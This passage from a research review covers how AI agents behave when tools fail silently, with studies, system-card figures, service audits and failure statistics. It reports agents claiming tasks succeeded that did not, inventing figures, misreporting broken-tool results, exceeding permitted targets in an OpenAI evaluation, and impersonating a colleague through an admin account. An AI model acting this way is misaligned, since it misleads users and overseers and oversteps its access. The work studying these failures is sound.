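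The timing also matters for scoring recovery. Of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged reservation only after claiming success, 26 no longer stood by the claim at the end. A test that checks only the final message could count these as recoveries, even though the agents had already given the customer false information. Researchers would need to check separately for any effect on the outside world.

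### How far judges agree

Researchers often use a language model to label what an agent did, and they test the labels by comparing two judges. Simple agreement can flatter them. If two judges each say that an agent noticed the fault in 90 of 100 runs, they would agree on 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the two judges agree on 90% of runs and would agree on 82% by chance, κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

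Kaynar and colleagues first had two Claude models sort 216 runs by behaviour, such as retry loops, drift from the goal or fabrication. The models chose the same category in 67 percent of runs (kappa 0.58). When they instead compared the agents' final answers with the known right answers, they agreed in 94 percent of the same runs (kappa 0.91), so the group based its fabrication rates on final answers. All the graders, including the one that produced the published figures, are Claude models, so comparing their grades wouldn't reveal a mistake they all make. But they are less likely to make such a mistake when they have the right answer in front of them.

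Kraishan also tried to separate agents that acknowledged a problem from those that noticed it and explained it away, but agreement between the model judge and a human reached a kappa of only 0.47. Merging the two categories raised it to 0.69. That is high enough to support the gap of more than 30 points between noticing signalled faults and noticing corrupted values. The 9-point gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models is less certain, and may partly reflect how the models write.

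Human labellers can agree closely and still be wrong. Three people labelled 100 of Gurram's runs as correct or incorrect, and their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.88, using a version for more than two judges). But they were comparing the answers with reference texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describe the task without giving the temperature. Gurram wrote a program that works out what the tools should have returned, then checks the agent's calls and the values it reported. The program disagreed with the majority of the labellers on 18 of the 85 runs it could check. The tool results supported the program in 16 of these and were unclear in the other two. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without using any tool.

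The next table compares four scoring methods. The last column shows how much the altered argument raised the rate of wrong answers in the same 1,085 pairs of runs.

| Scoring method | Kappa against human majority | Measured effect of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Program that checks the tool calls | 0.53 | +22.0 points |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.54 | +4.6 points |
| Majority of three model judges | 0.41 | +2.5 points |
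| Matching words from the reference text | −0.01 | −3.2 points |

The first two methods agree with people equally well, but one finds an effect nearly five times as large as the other. The three model judges together marked 67.2 percent of answers wrong before any fault was introduced, which left little room for the rate to rise. Word matching gets the direction of the effect wrong, since an answer about Manchester can still contain words from the reference text for London. Judges are also sensitive to their instructions. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, agreement with the human majority (kappa) ranged from 0.21 to 0.72.

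Gurram's program also has weaknesses. It marks a run wrong if the agent never repeats the call with the right argument, even if the final answer is sound, and this accounts for 22 of the 286 pairs that the altered argument spoiled. Gurram also developed the rules while looking at parts of the same data. Grading against a stored answer key is reliable only if someone has checked the key. In 360 of 945 tasks, the key that came with the benchmark contradicted the question put to the agent.

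He and colleagues found that people can label behaviour consistently if the rules specify exactly which event to look for. Three reviewers reached a kappa of 0.97 on whether an agent had adopted the fault. Automatic methods did worse. One of the better ones found most adoptions but pinpointed the first use of the false information in only 51 percent of cases. It also reported adoption in 16 of 30 runs in which the agent had met a fault without relying on it, and in 8 of 39 runs with no fault. Automatic judges tend to label a run as an adoption when they detect something wrong in it, which would inflate adoption rates in any study that relies on such judges without checking them.

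### Whether larger or newer models do better

Iannillo and colleagues compared two sizes of the open model gpt-oss, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. Each model ran 25 tasks three times in each of three agent frameworks under three conditions: a direct connection, a connection through the fault injector with no faults injected, and the same connection with faults. There were 1,350 runs in total. Faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

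The paper measures resilience by dividing each agent's score with faults by its score without them, so an agent that falls from 8 to 4 keeps half. The larger model kept no larger share than the smaller one, with an estimated difference of −0.009 and a 95 percent interval from −0.39 to 0.37. The paper's subtitle is "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", but the interval is wide enough that either model could be considerably more resilient. The two models also scored about the same without faults (8.37 and 8.13 on the runs they finished), so the larger one had little chance to show any extra ability on these tasks.

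The larger model finished 91.1 percent of the runs with faults, compared with 95.6 percent for the smaller model. About half of that gap was also present in runs without faults. Nearly all the unfinished runs hit the 50-minute time limit, and the larger model wrote longer outputs, so its lower rate may be due more to speed than to how it handles errors.

The framework may matter more than the model. Agents in LangChain lost less of their score than agents in the other two frameworks, though the statistical evidence is borderline. MCP-Bench's own framework also makes more tool calls, so its agents encountered an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 in LangChain.

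In tests by Kaynar's group, the larger Llama model did better than the smaller one, but without the fault-free scores it's hard to tell whether it handled faults better or was better in general. A model can be best at one but not the other, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in ToolMaze.

Newer models do better at some of these problems. In Limbo, GPT-6 Astra was more reliable than GPT-5.4 mini at checking whether an action had gone through before repeating it. Wrong values are still hard to catch, and even the best model in the e-commerce workflows missed most of them. Models of the same generation can differ sharply, as GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra did when the airline tool falsely reported success.

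### Developers' own tests

Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, which describe a model's safety testing. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 includes a test in which the model has to answer a question by browsing, but the browsing tools are broken. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions to the user. The card gives these rates, in percent, for GPT-5's reasoning version and its predecessor o3.

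| Test | GPT-5 Thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 11 | 61 |
| Question about an image that is missing | 9 | 87 |
| Coding task with an obstacle the agent can't remove | 17 | 47 |

These are large improvements, but OpenAI reports them about its own product and doesn't give the number of tasks behind them. It had also trained GPT-5 on similar situations, disabling tools or making them return error codes and rewarding the model for admitting that it couldn't finish. The gain may therefore be smaller for failures that look different from those in training. Agents already handle signalled failures such as error codes best, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would handle an unsignalled one, such as a price look-up that returns a wrong price of $48 with a success status.

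OpenAI also ran a monitor over a sample of conversations representative of real use. It flagged 2.1 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 4.8 percent of o3's, but these figures include deception unrelated to broken tools. OpenAI has since rerun its deception tests on GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the 2025 rates are not its latest.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI highlights a different test, which it designed after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. The model gets a difficult or impossible task, and OpenAI records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases when tested without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. The test measures whether an agent stays within its permissions, so an agent could pass it and still misreport what a broken tool returned. In a note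 added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

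## Evidence from real tools, recorded runs and incidents

In the experiments so far, researchers decided which tool would break and how. Their results show what an agent does when a price look-up returns $48 instead of $84, but not how often real look-ups go wrong this way. In 2026, three groups tested working services for failures that return no error. Others studied logs of failed runs and bug reports from agent projects. This evidence is closer to real use, but most of it lacks comparison runs in which nothing went wrong.

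### How real services handle a request

Many failures that return no error start with a small mistake in the request. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public services that scientists use to search for things such as genes, papers and chemicals. They sent each service a search with no filter, a search with a correct filter, and searches with two or three plausible but wrong filter names. For example, the NCBI gene database expects `human[orgn]` inside the search text, but a caller could easily write `organism=human` instead.

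Ten of the 15 services ignored at least one wrong name. They reported success and returned the count for the unfiltered search, which could be far too large.

| Service | Contents | Count returned | Correct count | Times too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL | drug-like chemicals | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 |
| UniProtKB | proteins | 55,460 | 666 | 83 |
| NCBI gene | genes | 37,885 | 1,567 | 24 |
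| Europe PMC | biomedical papers | 291,095 | 15,436 | 19 |
| iNaturalist | wildlife sightings | 18,185 | 11,212 | 1.6 |

Three services also dropped a filter if its value contained a typo, such as a malformed date. Six of the 14 services that Dip and colleagues could test for page limits sent fewer records than the request asked for, without returning an error. In all, 11 of the 15 services had at least one of these faults. We can't infer from this what share of calls fail, because it is a share of services. The researchers also chose the mistakes themselves.

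Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, studied why some mistakes produce an error and others don't. They sent flawed requests to commercial services from 27 vendors through Monid, an intermediary that gives callers one interface to many services. One service searches for people by job level and company size. It accepts `vp` for a vice president and `51,200` for a range of 51 to 200 employees.

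| Job level | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | no filter | 160,884 |

All four calls reported success. The empty result from the call with `vice_president` makes it look as if companies of that size have no vice presidents. The call with a hyphen in the range returned the same number as the call with no size filter, so the service must have ignored the range. Li and colleagues consider this more dangerous than the empty result, which might make a careful reader suspicious.

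Whether a flawed request produced an error depended on how the vendor had published the rule it broke. A schema, the machine-readable description of a tool's arguments, can list permitted values or set a format for software to check. All 111 requests that broke a rule of this kind produced an error. When the rule appeared only in a sentence for human readers, which software can't enforce, the services silently mishandled 44 of 61 requests. Monid's own software rejected 110 of the 111 requests before they reached a vendor, so the study doesn't show how the vendors would have handled them.

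The sample covers only cheap, read-only services available through Monid, and the researchers are affiliated with the organisation that runs it. To look beyond this sample, they scanned 2,501 published interface descriptions. In 40.1 percent of them, at least one rule appeared in prose but not in the schema.

A correct request can also get an incomplete answer. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited ToolUniverse, a platform that connects AI agents to scientific databases. They defined a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns information insufficient for the task, without any warning to the agent or the user. They sampled 63 databases at random. For each one, an agent read the documentation and bug reports and proposed likely faults. The researchers turned these into test queries, ran them through another agent and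 checked the results for 15 databases by hand.

The paper reports confirmed silent failures in 91 of the 198 test cases for those databases (46 percent). Every test case started as a suspected fault, so this share is not a failure rate. The paper describes the 15 databases in one place as randomly selected and in another as chosen for their documented candidate failures. The second method would raise the share further.

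Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in the interface that a database offers to other programs, and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects this interface to the agent. Missing data was the most common problem. For example, the AMPSphere website gives the probability that a peptide kills microbes, but its interface leaves this out, so an agent never receives it. The interface for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, supplies a field showing which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper drops it.

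Some of the 91 are missing features. For example, the KEGG pathway database has mapping tools on its website that programs can't call. An agent with no tool for a task faces a different problem from one that receives an incomplete record, and the total counts both.

Few of the failures started with the agent. In one that did, ChIP-Atlas, a genomics database, returned a score defined as −10 · log₁₀(Q), where a smaller Q means stronger statistical evidence. A score of 50 means Q is 0.00001. The agent ignored the formula and described the score as a general measure of confidence.

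### What agents make of these answers

Dip and colleagues also had agents answer counting questions with nine of the live services. With correct documentation, seven open models gave the right count in 92.1 percent of runs. When the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation to a name the service ignores, the same models gave a wrong count in 89.8 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna answered every question correctly with the right documentation, but with the changed filter name Sol and Terra were each wrong in 48.9 percent of runs and Luna in 75.6 percent. These three models may have known some of the real filter names from training.

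Unlike most evidence from real services, this test has a comparison without the fault, so the wrong name must have caused most of the errors. However, the researchers added the wrong name themselves and didn't measure how often real documentation contains a mistake like it.

Li and colleagues gave 12 models questions in ordinary English, along with the tools' unmodified documentation. For one argument of the people-search service, the description reads "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'." and lists no other accepted value. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a department name that the service didn't recognise. When an argument's description listed every accepted value, the models got the argument wrong in only 9 of 178 attempts.

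In 41 percent of the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the agent's final answer told the user that there were no such people, and in 28 percent it did so without any caveat. Another 12 percent of answers contained an invented figure, such as a claim that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies. In comparison runs where the service returned real rows, the models did not claim that nothing existed.

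Only 11 of the 94 agents tried a different value before answering, and none found one that returned data. Agents looking for information security staff tried `security`, `cybersecurity` and `infosec`, but the service lists them under `it`. Another agent searched for `engineering` twice, removed the filter and got a result covering 42,619,384 people, then tried `technology`. If it had reported 42 million as the number of engineers, the figure would have been wrong even though it came from the tool.

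Agents can also make a less specific request than the user did. A car-listing service describes vehicle condition as "used or new", although it also accepts `cpo` (certified pre-owned). When users asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for `used` in all 23 attempts and got a list of plausible cars of the wrong kind. Neither the tool nor the result shows the error, so only someone who compares the cars with the original question would notice.

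### What logs of failed runs contain

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs to find where the first error entered. The runs come from two public collections, Who&When and MAD, in which teams of agents answer questions or do programming tasks. The researchers left out the seven longest logs and labelled the rest in batches until their budget ran out, so the sample is not random. Claude labelled the runs from written instructions. The table shows the source of the first error that led to each failure.

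| Source of the first error | Runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 |
| Invented fact, result or argument | 25 |
| Misread or ignored result | 10 |
| Garbled handover between agents | 8 |
| Fault in a tool or its interface | 7 |
| Defective task description | 4 |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 |

Tool faults account for very few of these failures, but the labeller may have missed some, having no reason to blame a tool for a wrong value returned without an error. Some errors in other rows also involve tools. In one kind of made-up information, an agent passed a placeholder such as `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` to a tool, which then reported success.

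In 68 of the study's 95 runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven of these runs. In 41, the evidence reached an agent that never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on regardless. One agent, assigned to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

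This fits the finding by He and colleagues that agents sometimes pass on a false success message after seeing evidence against it. But Wang and colleagues labelled only failed runs, and agents in successful runs may ignore contrary evidence just as often without failing. A labeller who knows a run failed can also spot a contradiction more easily than an agent partway through it. No people checked the labels for this study. People had earlier marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's choice of the first error was within one step of it in 59 percent of those runs.

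An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in the whole sample fully removed an error, and only four removed part of one. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the old one. This resembles the e-commerce runs in which agents retrieved the right value but still answered wrongly.

Agents may never tell the user about these problems. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for false success, where an agent says it has completed a task but the state of the environment shows it hasn't. The sample was 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, and 1,879 on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps.

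In the tau2-bench tasks where only the agent could act, 45 to 48 percent of failures ended in false success, compared with 3 percent in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer also had to carry out steps. This may be because a customer trying to get a phone working notices sooner that it still doesn't work. The rate was 75.8 percent among AppWorld runs in which a coding agent assessed its own work and stated the outcome.

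Neither benchmark is designed around broken tools, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a tool fault leads to false success. They do suggest that agents would make some false claims even if every tool worked. Language models that judged the runs were also poor at spotting false success. The best scored 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On tau2-bench, the judges relied on how confident the agent's closing message sounded.

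### Bug reports and the failures missing from them

For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected bug reports and accepted code changes from 40 popular Python projects for building or running agents. They used keyword searches and a language model to filter these down to 13,602 items, then classified by hand a random sample of 385, with each type of project represented in proportion. The published counts for the categories add up to only 370.

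The largest group, 155 faults, concerns the software around the agent, and 72 of those involve installing or updating other software. Another 62 faults arise where agents connect to tools and outside systems. The 47 faults in failure handling matter most here, because they can turn a signalled failure into an unsignalled one before the model sees the result. For example, the database tool MindsDB failed to pass on errors from a deletion, so a caller could believe the deletion had worked.

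Bug reports rarely trace what the agent did with a fault. Only 24 of the 352 symptoms that Shah and colleagues list are odd agent behaviour, compared with 68 runtime errors and 45 unhandled exceptions. Developers report crashes because crashes stop their work. But like the bug reports that Iannillo and colleagues used, this sample probably misses wrong values that nobody noticed, so it can't show how common such values are.

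The same symptom can also have several causes, as *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) points out in its classification of failures. A tool call may fail because the agent wrote a wrong argument, the service was down, or the response was malformed and nothing on the agent's side checked it. These problems need different fixes, so a developer can't choose the right one from a count of "tool failures".

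### Three cases

The cases below come from simulated or test environments, so no customer lost money or data. Unlike the totals above, they show how an agent or its harness reached a bad outcome.

#### The bonding station with no defects

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a factory. Chethan, who works at Siemens Digital Industries Software, was developing the agent on simulated production data, which a Qwen3-32B model could look up with 12 tools. When a user asked for defect trends at the bonding station, the model had to supply a station identifier and made up `BOND-1`. The real identifier was `S4`.

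The database returned no rows for `BOND-1`. The agent took this as proof that there had been no defects and reported that quality at the station was excellent. In the simulated plant, the bonding station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week. Chethan says the answer also included a chart of failure types, which the empty result can't have supplied, but doesn't explain where the chart came from.

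The database was working correctly, and `BOND-1` is a sensible name for a bonding station. The mistake went unnoticed because the tool accepted any text as an identifier and returned the same result for a nonexistent station as for one without defects. A manager who trusted the answer might have sent inspectors to the wrong part of the line.

Chethan then asked 72 ordinary questions across six simulated industries, and the model invented an identifier for 31 of them (43 percent). According to the paper's text, 27 of these 31 returned an empty result, which the agent misread as "no data available" or "no issues found". However, the results table lists 27 empty results as a separate group from valid queries, so it is unclear how many empty results came from invented identifiers. Chethan also doesn't report how often the agent made the more serious claim that there were no problems.

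#### The message to the wrong colleague

In an example run from Wang and colleagues, an agent in a simulated software company has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent is logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It changes the name on its own account to "Alex Turner" in the user settings, then sends its question to a different colleague, addressing the message to Alex.

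For the remaining 81 turns, the agent reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with no code copied and the account still under the wrong name. The rename and the message both succeeded, so the agent received no error. Two of the tool results contained evidence of the mix-up, but the agent never used it.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) proposes a formal model for problems that checks on single calls miss. Under this model, a workflow is correct only if the external effects it leaves behind are consistent with one another and with the task. In the paper's example, an agent booking a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros could successfully book a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel and still exceed the budget. The paper argues that better retries and recovery can't solve this alone, because tools provide too little information about what their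 actions did and whether they can be undone.

#### The answer that no agent wrote

The third case is a fault in the harness. Wang and colleagues repeatedly saw runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents led by an orchestrator that plans the work, end the same way. The model provider's content filter blocked the orchestrator's call to its language model, and the harness received an explicit error. The harness then printed a line marked as the final answer, although no agent had produced one.

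A text search, which doesn't depend on Claude's labels, found the crash in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the Who&When collection (45 percent), and 25 of these ended with an answer from the harness. In 21 of those 25 runs, the collection's human annotators blamed the failure on an agent other than the orchestrator, usually the one that browses the web. Anyone who used their labels to decide which agent to improve would be working on the wrong part of the system.

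## One faulty tool as the common cause of several failures

When the price look-up wrongly returns $48, the payment, the accounts entry and the email that rely on it are all wrong, but only one thing has failed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and have methods for estimating how much such failures weaken a system. A few researchers have started to apply these methods to AI agents, though most of the numbers they use are still assumptions.

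### How an early error spreads

Gurram's paired runs measure how often an error in the first step leads to a wrong final answer. The altered argument made a working tool return accurate data about the wrong city, patient or date. Agents answered correctly in 516 of the unaltered runs, and in 286 of these cases (55 percent) they answered incorrectly in the altered run.

In some altered runs, the agent made no call or the tool rejected it, so no wrong data came back. In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and the tools rejected none, the share of wrong answers rose from 26.3 to 71.0 percent. This 45-point rise is weaker evidence than the 22-point rise over all pairs, because Gurram had to choose these pairs based on what happened in the altered runs.

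In 157 of the 286 spoiled runs, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, and it usually reported values that the right data didn't support. In 48 it skipped a required call, in 39 it declined to answer, and in 27 it claimed a result or an action that no tool call had produced. A developer who sorted these runs by symptom would see several problems, although most had the same origin.

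Gurram first tried to measure the spread stage by stage, including how often an error that affected the run led to a wrong answer. Gurram later withdrew that estimate because a run counted as affected only if its answer had already been marked wrong, so the rate was always 100 percent.

In a team of agents, one agent's findings become another's input, so an error can spread further. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed, shortened, replayed or altered messages between agents in 100 tasks, including web shopping, software repair and office work. An agent that receives half a message is in much the same position as one that receives half a tool result.

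The teams had three layouts. In the sequential layout, a worker's findings pass to a verifier and then to the agent that decides. The flat layout also sends the findings straight from the worker to the deciding agent. In the hierarchical layout, a supervisor assigns the work, then verifies the findings and decides.

Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 89.4 percent changed something later in the run, such as an agent accepting incomplete evidence, and 80.2 percent were followed by a failed task. The second figure overstates the damage, since some of these tasks would have failed anyway. The scoring is also strict. One run gave the right answer but counted as a failure because the message was missing three pieces of evidence.

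On tasks that a team had completed without a fault, adding the fault made the team fail in about 97 percent of cases in the sequential and hierarchical layouts, and in 37 to 62 percent in the flat layout, depending on the model.

The next table shows where a lost message did the most harm. It gives the percentage of website-administration tasks that DeepSeek V4 Flash completed when one message never arrived.

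| Layout | Request to the worker | Result returned to the worker | Worker's findings passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| Hierarchical | 94.6 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| Flat | 87.0 | 75.9 | 94.4 |

When the worker lost a result partway through its work, it could often look up the data again. In 82 of 110 sequential and hierarchical runs, it later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs without another table all failed. Once the worker had finished, no agent looked up the data again, so the run failed if the worker's findings were lost, unless a second route carried them.

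That second route helped only with faults that occurred after the routes had split. Across all the tasks, it raised success by about 66 points when the worker's findings were lost on the way to the next agent, but by less than one point when the fault came earlier, because an earlier fault affected both routes.

### Common causes and the beta factor

Suppose two pumps each fail on one day in a hundred. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. But if they draw power from the same line, both stop whenever the line fails, so the second pump adds much less protection than it would if the failures were independent.

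Engineers describe the size of this effect with the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failure probability that comes from a common cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply it to AI systems that check other AI systems. If the common cause strikes with probability c, and the component otherwise fails on its own with probability q, then

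p = c + (1 − c)q  and  β = c / p

Here p is the component's total probability of failure. Beta ranges from 0, when none of the component's failures have a common cause, to 1, when all of them do. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the safety standard IEC 61508 gives an expected beta of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics with diverse designs.

Components can also fail together even when they share no parts. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, 27 versions of a program written independently to one specification failed together far more often than independence would predict. In later theory, this happens because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that one version fails on is likely to make others fail too.

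### The refund as a worked example

Suppose that the price look-up returns a wrong value 2 percent of the time and that the agent misses 41 percent of these errors, which is the miss rate in Kraishan's trials with corrupted values. The probability that a wrong price gets through is then

c = 0.02 × 0.41 = 0.0082

Suppose also that paying the refund, entering it in the accounts and emailing the customer each fail 3 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, such as a mistyped amount. A wrong price that gets through spoils all three steps. The total failure probability of any one step is

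p = 0.0082 + 0.9918 × 0.03 ≈ 0.038

and beta is 0.0082 / 0.038, or about 0.22. The 2 and 3 percent are invented for the example, and nobody has measured either for a real refund agent.

The next table compares this with three independent steps that fail equally often. It counts refunds out of 10,000.

| Outcome | Steps share the look-up | Steps fail independently |
|---|---|---|
| The payment is wrong | 380 | 380 |
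| At least one step is wrong | 948 | 1,096 |
| All three steps are wrong | 82 | 0.5 |

Both columns have the same total number of step failures, about 1,139. With a shared look-up, more of these failures fall on the same refunds. This affects fewer customers, but all three steps fail together about 150 times as often (a probability of 0.0082 instead of 0.000055).

### Why a cross-check suffers and a chain doesn't

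A refund succeeds only if all three of its steps work. One wrong step already makes it a failure, so further wrong steps in the same refund don't add to the count. Grouping the failures into fewer refunds therefore leaves more refunds with no mistakes, and the number with at least one wrong step falls from 1,096 to 948.

By contrast, if the shop cross-checks the payment, the accounts entry and the email, it will notice a mistake as long as one of them differs. After a wrong look-up, all three show the same wrong amount, so the check misses it. Three unrelated mistakes would rarely produce the same amount, so even 0.5 in 10,000 overstates how often independent errors would get past the check.

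Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, prove the general rule. For two components with success probabilities s₁ and s₂,

P(both succeed) = s₁s₂ + Cov

P(both fail) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) + Cov

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the components tend to succeed or fail together. Positive covariance raises the probability that both work and the probability that both fail by the same amount, so it helps a system that needs both components and hurts a system that needs only one.

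The best way to improve the refund agent therefore depends on which failures matter most. These figures are again out of 10,000 refunds.

| Change | At least one step wrong | All three steps wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 948 | 82 |
| Halve c, to 0.0041 | 911 | 41 |
| Halve the 3 percent, to 1.5 percent | 522 | 82 |

Halving the unrelated errors nearly halves the number of refunds with a mistake, but it barely reduces the 82 refunds whose records agree on the wrong amount. Reducing those requires a lower c. The shop could halve c by halving either the look-up's error rate or the share of wrong prices the agent misses.

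Adding more records from the same look-up doesn't help much either. With two steps, 91 refunds in 10,000 go wrong in every step; with three or four steps, 82 do. Ghanem and Al-Bander prove that in this model no number of checks can bring this rate below the common-cause probability.

### Checks that share a tool

Companies sometimes have several AI reviewers vote before an agent does something risky, such as deleting a copy of a database. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) simulated such votes on 450 unsafe proposals, each needing approval from two of three reviewers. The reviewers approved 0.4 percent of the proposals when there was no fault and 97.8 percent when all three relied on the same faulty tool.

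No language models took part in this simulation. Each simulated reviewer exposed to the faulty tool approved the unsafe action with a fixed probability of about 0.91, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of three approve is then

3 × 0.91² × 0.09 + 0.91³ ≈ 0.977

so the 97.8 percent follows almost entirely from the assumption that a faulty tool nearly always fools a reviewer. If it fooled each reviewer 41 percent of the time, the same formula would give 37 percent. That is still far above 0.4 percent, but it describes a much less dramatic problem.

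He and Yu also varied the reviewers' models and evidence. The table shows the percentage of unsafe proposals that passed after a fault in one source.

| Reviewers | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3 | 74.4 |
| Different models, same evidence | 96.8 | 72.7 |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7 | 0.1 |

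Changing the models made almost no difference, but He and Yu's comparison left out faults in the models themselves, which are the faults that using different models would protect against. The table therefore can't show how useful different models would be in practice.

He and Yu's more general contribution is a way to count real safeguards by finding the smallest number of separate faults that could reach enough reviewers to approve an action. If one price table feeds three of five reviewers and three approvals are enough, that number is 1. Adding more reviewers can't raise it unless the group also requires more approvals.

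The answer also depends on how far back someone traces the data, because two services that look separate may read from the same database. For the refund agent, the order page and the invoice might both copy the price from the table that holds the wrong $48, and comparing them would then not reveal the error.

He and Yu have written 120 tasks for testing real models this way but haven't reported results. In one task, reviewers vote on a proposal to delete a database copy that still has three active queries. One monitoring source wrongly shows none, while two others show the activity. The task tests whether the reviewers who see the accurate sources reject the deletion and outvote the one who sees the faulty source.

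Zhou and colleagues have evidence from real models. They gave the teams software that checked the evidence in a message and requested it again if something was wrong. When the fault affected only the first delivery, the check raised the sequential team's successes from 0 to 18 of 18 runs. When the fault also affected the repeat deliveries, the sequential team failed every run. The flat team succeeded in all 18 runs in both situations because its second route was clean, but it failed every run once the fault reached that route too.

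These tests are small, but their results are consistent with a larger comparison in the same study. Switching a team to a different model rescued 0.2 to 4.5 percent of its failed runs, while switching it to the flat layout rescued 19 to 27 percent. The flat layout provided an undamaged copy of the findings, which a better model could not supply.

Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that even a simple checking program with no language model inherits a connector's faults if it reads the same records through that connector as the agent. They cite a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and set aside 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the software stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. The company could sign such a reading to prove that nobody had altered it, but the signature would cover only the first part of the page.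 Similarly, if an agent received only half of a revenue table, a second program that totalled the same half would confirm the agent's wrong total.

Voting is most useful when reviewers receive good data and make different mistakes. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on reading saved web pages about chemicals and listing the official hazard statements. On the seven substances with several statements, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 69, and a small Qwen model made 30 in 70. A majority vote made one error in 70, so it protected against the weaker models' errors but did no better than the best model.

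All three models read the same saved page, so none could have caught an error in the page itself. Tunctürk and colleagues say the same of any error that all the copies receive from an earlier step. The code that counts the votes is also a common cause. If it fails with probability v, and two or more models fail together with probability Φ, the whole system fails with probability v + (1 − v)Φ. Adding models can reduce Φ, but the system's failure probability never falls below v. They estimate that a vote counter that failed 5 percent of the time would remove most of the vote's advantage over the middle model.

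### Checks that share a model

Reviewers can also fail together when every tool works, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this with 18,000 short retail and finance jobs, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Two agents worked in sequence, and a program checked each one's work against fixed rules. The first agent always used one Mistral model. The second used that model, a smaller Mistral model or a Google model.

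| Second agent's model | First agent fails (%) | Second agent fails (%) | Both fail (%) | Both fail if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4 | 37.2 | 36.3 | 14.6 |
| Another model, same company | 39.3 | 50.8 | 38.2 | 19.9 |
| A different company's model | 37.9 | 36.9 | 33.1 | 14.0 |

When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90 percent of the jobs where at least one did, so a second copy added little protection. Both succeeded in 59.7 percent of all same-model jobs, compared with the 38.1 percent expected if their outcomes were independent. The rate of joint failure was also about 22 points higher than independence would predict, as the covariance rule requires.

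Part of the overlap could come from the handover, since a mistake by the first agent gives the second a worse starting point. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same pattern in two other layouts, where the agents never saw each other's work. Using a different model weakened the link between the agents' failures in all three layouts, but choosing one from a different company made no consistent further difference.

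Even agents from different companies failed together more than twice as often as they would if their failures were independent. Some jobs may be hard for any small model. The models have 8 to 24 billion parameters, and the failures of stronger models might overlap less or more.

Larger panels show a similar overlap. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. If the pairwise correlation between the judges' mistakes is ρ, the number of independent judges that n of them are worth is

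n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

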